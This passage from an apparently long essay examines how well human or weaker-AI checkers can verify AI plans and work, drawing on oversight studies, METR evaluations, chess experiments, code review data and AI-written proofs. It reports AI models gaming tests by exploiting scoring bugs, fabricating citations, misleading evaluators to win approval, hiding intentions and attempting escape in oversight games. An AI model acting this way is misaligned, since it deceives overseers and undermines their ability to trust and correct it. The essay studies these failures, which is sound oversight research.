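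Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults for one of the three settings, the question task with general preferences, and switched to a newer model that could read the whole passage. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating. When they made the missing information unavailable again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, and the reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy. The original effect may therefore depend partly on the older model. They did not repeat the human study, and they don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

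The human results still describe how people judged those particular models, but they are poor evidence about ordinary training, in which developers give the model and the reward model the information they need. However, the faulty setup resembles a situation that matters for plans, in which the planner can't do the task and the checker lacks the relevant facts. The planner can then raise its score only by becoming more persuasive. When the passage was available, the models won approval more easily by being right. This fits both Christiano's expectation that good work wins when the evaluation is thorough enough and Wentworth's worry about proposals that nobody can evaluate thoroughly.

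Other researchers describe the same gap in newer systems. *The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 analysis of AI coding agents, argues that verification has become the harder problem, because every test only approximates what people want and training widens the gap. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives an everyday example. Telling a well-sourced answer from one that only looks well sourced requires looking up the sources, and training pipelines usually skip that step because it is expensive. The paper also reports that models trained on 80 tasks that were easy to cheat on later misbehaved in very different situations.

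Developers can reward a planner for writing plans that are easy to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes 2024 work in which researchers repeatedly trained a model to write solutions that a much smaller model could evaluate. It notes that the method is meant to produce clear reasoning more than true conclusions. A weak checker is more likely to judge a plan correctly if it can follow the plan, but the plan may still contain a false assumption that the checker shares.

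### A test that the model gamed

In the summer of 2026, the difference between passing a check and doing the work showed up in one of the main measurements of AI ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). The tasks are mostly in software, and programs score the results.

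When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. It counted as cheating any attempt that exploited bugs in the test or used methods the task ruled out. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
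|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that METR's tasks can measure |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. If nobody had noticed the cheating, the model's apparent ability would have been at least 24 times what METR's standard method gives. The scoring programs were the checkers here, and they accepted work that their programmers would have rejected.

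METR was partly reassured because the cheating was fairly overt and OpenAI had reported other incidents to it, which suggested that people would probably catch worse behaviour too. But METR said it might become more worried if later models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. It approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its written reasoning, because such training would have pushed the model to conceal its intentions. More generally, it seems sensible not to reward the planner based on the checker's verdicts, so that the checker stays useful for longer. However, developers then give up one way of correcting the bad behaviour they see.

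### How success changes with the skill gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly a weaker checker loses ground as its opponent gets stronger. They had many language models play four games, with one side trying to defeat the oversight and the other trying to maintain it. They rated each model in both roles using the Elo system from chess. If the opponent is d points ahead in a game, the checker wins with probability

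1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

so at a gap of 400 points it wins one game in eleven. They then estimated how a model's rating in each game depends on its general ability, for which they used its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

These are their estimates for an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | What the checker has to do | Estimated success |
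|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one player with a secret hostile role | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains a malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate is only an apparent exception, because its 51.7% rate is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The rates fall further as the gap widens. In every game except Backdoor Code, general ability helped the checker more than it helped the opponent. In Backdoor Code, stronger models produced working malicious code more often, but their code was no harder to spot.

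The estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Whether stages help depends on which side has the advantage when both are equally able. Suppose neither side does, and each point of general ability is worth a point in the game. Against an opponent 400 points ahead, a single check succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, so both succeed only 6% of the time. Now suppose the game favours the checker by 400 points at equal ability. A single check succeeds 50% of the time, and two steps succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% overall. Small steps therefore make use of an existing checking advantage but can't create one.

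Engels and colleagues also consider repeated oversight, where one failure means losing control permanently. If each round has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of still being in control drops to about half after 69 rounds. The calculation is the same as for the 300 tries, except that here the tries accumulate over time.

The games are much simpler than real oversight, and the models deceived because their instructions told them to. People could often spot the malicious code at a glance, and in Wargames another AI decided who had won. The percentages are best read as a sign of the direction of change.

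### Choosing between honest and lying advisers

A few amateur chess players tried something closer to a person judging an AI's advice. *Deception Chess* describes their first game, in which a weak player took advice from three stronger players while playing a computer. Two of the advisers wanted him to lose, and he didn't know which. By the organiser's rough estimate, the computer was 400 rating points stronger than he was, so he would have expected to score about 9% without help.

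The player won. He found it much easier to judge whether a suggested move would improve his position than to think of a good move, and he recognised good suggestions that he wouldn't have considered himself. This supports the claim that checking is easier than producing. But at the end he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had given mostly good advice to build trust, and planned to betray him later. The liar once made up a danger to steer the player away from the honest adviser's suggestion, but computer analysis later found that the danger was real, so the lie may have saved the game. The computer opponent also played badly, and the liar thought he could have done real damage if the game had lasted another 15 moves.

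The second game had a wider skill gap, because the player was new to chess. This time he judged his advisers well. By the end he was sure one was lying, and when he learned there was a second liar, he named the right one with 90% confidence. But he still lost the game after he ran short of time and captured a rook on a liar's advice, while the honest adviser insisted it was a terrible mistake. He lost his queen on the next move.

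The organiser never held a third game. One reader who praised the first game still thought it didn't bear strongly on whether people can get AI to do alignment research. Two games with different players, ratings and opponents can't establish a trend, but they do suggest how a wider skill gap might hurt the checker. The beginner couldn't follow the play more than one or two moves ahead, so the advisers had to argue from general strategy. This made it harder for the honest adviser to show that his advice was better than the liars'.

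## Plans too long or too novel for the checker to follow

The beginner in the second chess game could see only one or two moves ahead, so he had to judge his advisers rather than their moves. A checker can fail to follow a plan because it has more steps than anyone has time to read, or because it depends on an idea the checker has never seen. Extra time helps with a long plan made of familiar steps, but it may not help with a three-line plan that depends on an unfamiliar idea.

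### Ten thousand steps and a billion moves

If a plan has 10,000 steps, and each independently has a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a serious flaw that the checker misses, the chance that at least one such flaw gets through is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. To bring this down to 1%, the checker would have to let through a serious flaw in only about one step in a million, a hundredfold improvement.

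Much longer plans can be far easier to check. The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 30 discs this takes 2^30 − 1 = 1,073,741,823 moves, and someone who checked one move per second would need 34 years. But a short rule produces all of them. To move n discs from peg A to peg C:

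- Move the n − 1 smaller discs from A to B, using this same rule.
- Move the largest disc from A to C.
- Move the n − 1 smaller discs from B to C, using this same rule.

With one disc, the rule makes a single legal move. If it works for n − 1 discs, it also works for n, because the largest disc stays at the bottom while the others move and never gets in their way. When the largest disc has to move, the others are all on B, so C is free. The rule therefore works for two discs, then for three, and so on up to 30. By following this argument, a checker can approve a plan of about a billion moves in a few minutes.

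A plan's length matters less than its structure, and in particular whether one argument can cover many steps. Lean could check the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof because each line of any proof has to follow from earlier ones by the same few rules.

Practical plans also often repeat the same steps. Suppose a plan's 10,000 steps are vaccinations that all follow one procedure, and the procedure has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a flaw that the checker misses. The chance of any flaw getting through is then 0.01%, compared with 63% for 10,000 unrelated steps that each carry the same risk. But a flaw in the procedure would affect all 10,000 people, so the average number of flawed steps is one in both cases. The real gain is in checking time. A checker with 10,000 minutes could give each of 10,000 unrelated steps only one minute, but could spend about four working weeks on a single procedure. It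 would still have to look for cases that the procedure doesn't fit, such as patients with an allergy.

### Reviewing twice as much work

The 63% figure depends on the checker being as careful with the last step as with the first. There is some evidence on this from software companies, where AI now writes much of the code and people are supposed to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before merging.

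By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
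| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Most of the extra reviews therefore left no record of what the reviewer had considered, though some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong.

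Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI close without explicit review, and that contributors who own little of the code get approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. Careful review also seems no quicker for AI-written code than for human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers took 11.8% more rounds when AI had written the code. At the company, pull requests that it labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than comparable ones by the same developers.

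Despite all this, the company's share of reverts, which undo earlier changes, stayed flat or fell slightly. The merge rate fell gradually from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues consider a slight drop. They also found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than to submit a new feature.

These figures are evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If unread code had often broken things at once, developers would have had to undo more of it. But developers revert a change only when somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were reading the code. Security holes and tangled code that is hard to maintain can go unnoticed for years, and the steepest rise in AI-written changes began only about five months before the data end. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, since a lenient reviewer also merges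 most of what arrives. Flat rates could mean that the AI reviewers replaced the human ones well or that quick human approvals had never caught much, and He and colleagues say they can't rule out hidden problems. A software company can test unread code by merging it because it can undo a bad change.

### Proofs that were hard to follow

Novelty can make a flaw hard to find even for a checker with plenty of time. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a short proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood found a flaw. At one point Kempe swapped colours along two chains of regions at once. Either swap is harmless alone, but together they can give two neighbours the same colour. Heawood drew a map on which this happens. Anybody could confirm the flaw from this map, but finding it took eleven years,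 even though Kempe had not tried to hide it.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem in 1976, using a computer to check far more cases than a person could. Liu (2026) recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that this began a long debate about whether a proof that no human can check in full counts as a proof.

In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with a large amount of computation. After about four years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was right but couldn't certify all of it. Hales then led a project, completed in 2014, to write the proof in a form that a program could check line by line. The referees' 99% certainty was enough for a journal to publish the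 proof, but it would be a poor basis for approving a plan that could cause a catastrophe.

AI has made such formal proofs much easier to write, but it has also produced more mathematics than people can read. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all by an unreleased model, and withdrew three within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen others.

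Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had formal proofs in Lean by late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but he thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs that haven't been checked in Lean. Three withdrawals out of 722 is weak evidence that the rest are sound, because withdrawals, like reverts, count only the errors that somebody has found.

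Some of the papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read one about a favourite problem and found it unintelligible. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, searched 38 of the 372 groups of results for reusable ideas and left their validity to later study.

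AI checkers may help. Liu's group built a system in which one AI proposes errors in a proof and another tries to confirm them. In all eleven OpenAI preprints it examined, the system found mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had overlooked. Using the older GPT-5.6 Sol, it also found an error in a number theory paper in which twelve rounds of review by newer models found none. Liu helped develop the tools and chose these comparisons, so the comparisons don't show how often the system misses errors, but they do suggest that a well-organised check can make up for a weaker model.

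### A valid certificate for a different proof

Even when a Lean check passes, the written proof that people read may be wrong. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example. A user shows a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 this gives −1 while the original gives 1. When the user asks the chatbot to translate the proof into Lean, the chatbot uses the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepts the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the written proof still contains the error.

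Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one point the paper states a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves, and the paper and the code use different arguments to reach their estimates. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

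The difference would matter more for a plan. Suppose an AI gives a hospital a readable treatment plan, along with a formal version and a proof that the formal version never exceeds a safe dose. If the nurses follow the readable version and its doses differ from those in the formal version, the proof doesn't protect their patients.

Most plans have no machine check, because Lean needs an exact definition of every term, and nobody has one for "the staff will follow the instructions" or "unacceptable harm". Exact statements are hard to write even in mathematics. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents formal statements, written and reviewed by people, of results from 50 papers. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them, and in seven more cases found that the original paper had left out an assumption without which its theorem was false. A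 larger collection of 3,604 formal statements has needed 511 corrections. These statements translate claims that mathematicians had already tried to state precisely, and a typical plan is much less precise to begin with.

A program can still check parts of a plan. For example, it can confirm that a drug trial's doses add up and that no patient has two appointments at once. The checker then has more time for the parts that no program can judge, such as whether the drug is likely to cause harm.

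### Which novel ideas people can judge

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, makes a distinction that is useful for those parts. In discussing whether AI could take over alignment research, he sorts research by how people can tell whether it is good. Sometimes they only have to see whether a number went up, such as a model's score on a test. More often they run experiments, compare predictions with results and check the mathematics, as scientists normally do, which is harder but usually workable. What he calls conceptual research offers neither a testable prediction nor a formal proof, so people can only think about it and argue. He is less hopeful about judging such work, because fields that depend on argument, such as philosophy, futurism and politics, have a worse record of reaching agreement.

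A very strange plan may be easy to judge if it has a quick and harmless test. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but astronomers could compare its predictions with the orbit of Mercury. A plan for keeping the peace for thirty years, by contrast, may be hard to judge even if every word of it is familiar.

An argument that a dangerous new technology is safe falls partly into the conceptual group, because nobody wants to test the technology by letting it fail. Carlsmith points out that engineers handle a similar problem when they approve rockets and nuclear plants, because they understand the tested cases well enough to draw conclusions about untested ones. A checker can do the same for a novel plan if there is enough experience with similar plans. Without that experience, AI help may not be enough. Carlsmith doubts that people recruited online for small paid tasks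 could judge new work in string theory, however much help they had.

He suggests measuring how much such help improves checking, for instance by planting errors in philosophical arguments and counting how many of them people catch with AI assistance. This would be better than guessing. But researchers can plant only the kinds of error they can think of, and the important error may, like Kempe's, be of a kind nobody has thought of.

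### Splitting the plan or carrying it out in stages

People who can't follow a whole plan can split it among several checkers, but then nobody may check how the parts interact. A plan with 10,000 steps has about 50 million pairs of steps. If 100 checkers take 100 steps each, only about 1% of those pairs fall within one checker's share. The flaw in Kempe's proof of the four-color theorem was in a pair of steps that were each harmless alone. A dishonest planner could exploit this gap, much as a fraudster divides a large transfer into payments that each fall below the reporting limit.

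Splitting a plan into parts works well when each part comes with an exact statement of the conditions it needs and the state it produces. In the Towers of Hanoi, moving the smaller discs leaves the largest one untouched, so a checker can approve the parts separately. The halving method from debate also depends on an exact description of the state at each midpoint. A planner can often design a plan this way, as engineers do when they build machines from standard parts, but this excludes plans that work better because their parts interact closely.

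Another response is to carry out the plan in reversible stages and look at the results of each before starting the next. The checker then has to judge what has happened, which is usually easier than predicting it. Working in stages takes time, and a small stage can miss a rare harm. Suppose a drug seriously injures one person in 10,000. A trial on 3,000 people has a 74% chance of producing no cases. If ten million people then take the drug, about 1,000 will be injured, and withdrawing the drug won't undo their injuries.

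Some plans can't be carried out in stages. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, the whole country had to change at once, because switching half the drivers first would have been far more dangerous than either system. Other plans have reversible early stages and a final one that can't be undone. A planner that wants approval for the final stage has good reason to make the early ones go well, like the patient liar in the first chess game.

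### Trusting the planner's record, or refusing the plan

People can also judge the planner instead of the plan. Carlsmith gives the example of a string theory textbook. A reader who can't follow the physics can still consider the authors' reputations and the review the book went through. Most real checks combine this with reading the work itself. Researchers could train an AI on physics problems of one level, measure how well it does on harder problems that people can still mark, and use the trend to predict how it will do on problems too hard for people to mark. Carlsmith stresses that this works only if the AI isn't behaving well to earn trust.

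Even an honest track record supports only limited conclusions. If a planner has produced 1,000 plans without a disaster, its true disaster rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), and that assumes the next plan resembles the earlier ones. This assumption is weakest for plans too novel to judge, which are the ones for which people tend to rely on the record.

A record can also leave out the failures. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI says it gave its model about 4,000 problems. The release covered 372. Sutherland argued that OpenAI should also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Someone who saw only the 722 manuscripts would think much more highly of the model than someone who knew it had produced publishable results on about one problem in eleven.

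The remaining option is to refuse any plan that the checker can't follow, perhaps sending it back for a clearer version. This is the safest response to a single plan, but some of the refused plans would have been very valuable. The colleague who found one of OpenAI's papers unintelligible said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". Liu thinks that many of the results, if correct, would be milestones in their fields. Rejecting a correct proof only delays the result, since someone else can prove the theorem later, but refusing an unexplained drug like the one in Leike's example could lead to deaths that the drug would have prevented.

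Refusal is also hard to sustain when work arrives faster than people can read it. If each reviewer at the software company had handled no more pull requests than before, they would have reviewed only about half of the new volume, and the company would have missed its target. The company kept to its target, and by April 2026 almost a third of pull requests had no human reviewer, though an AI reviewed many of these.
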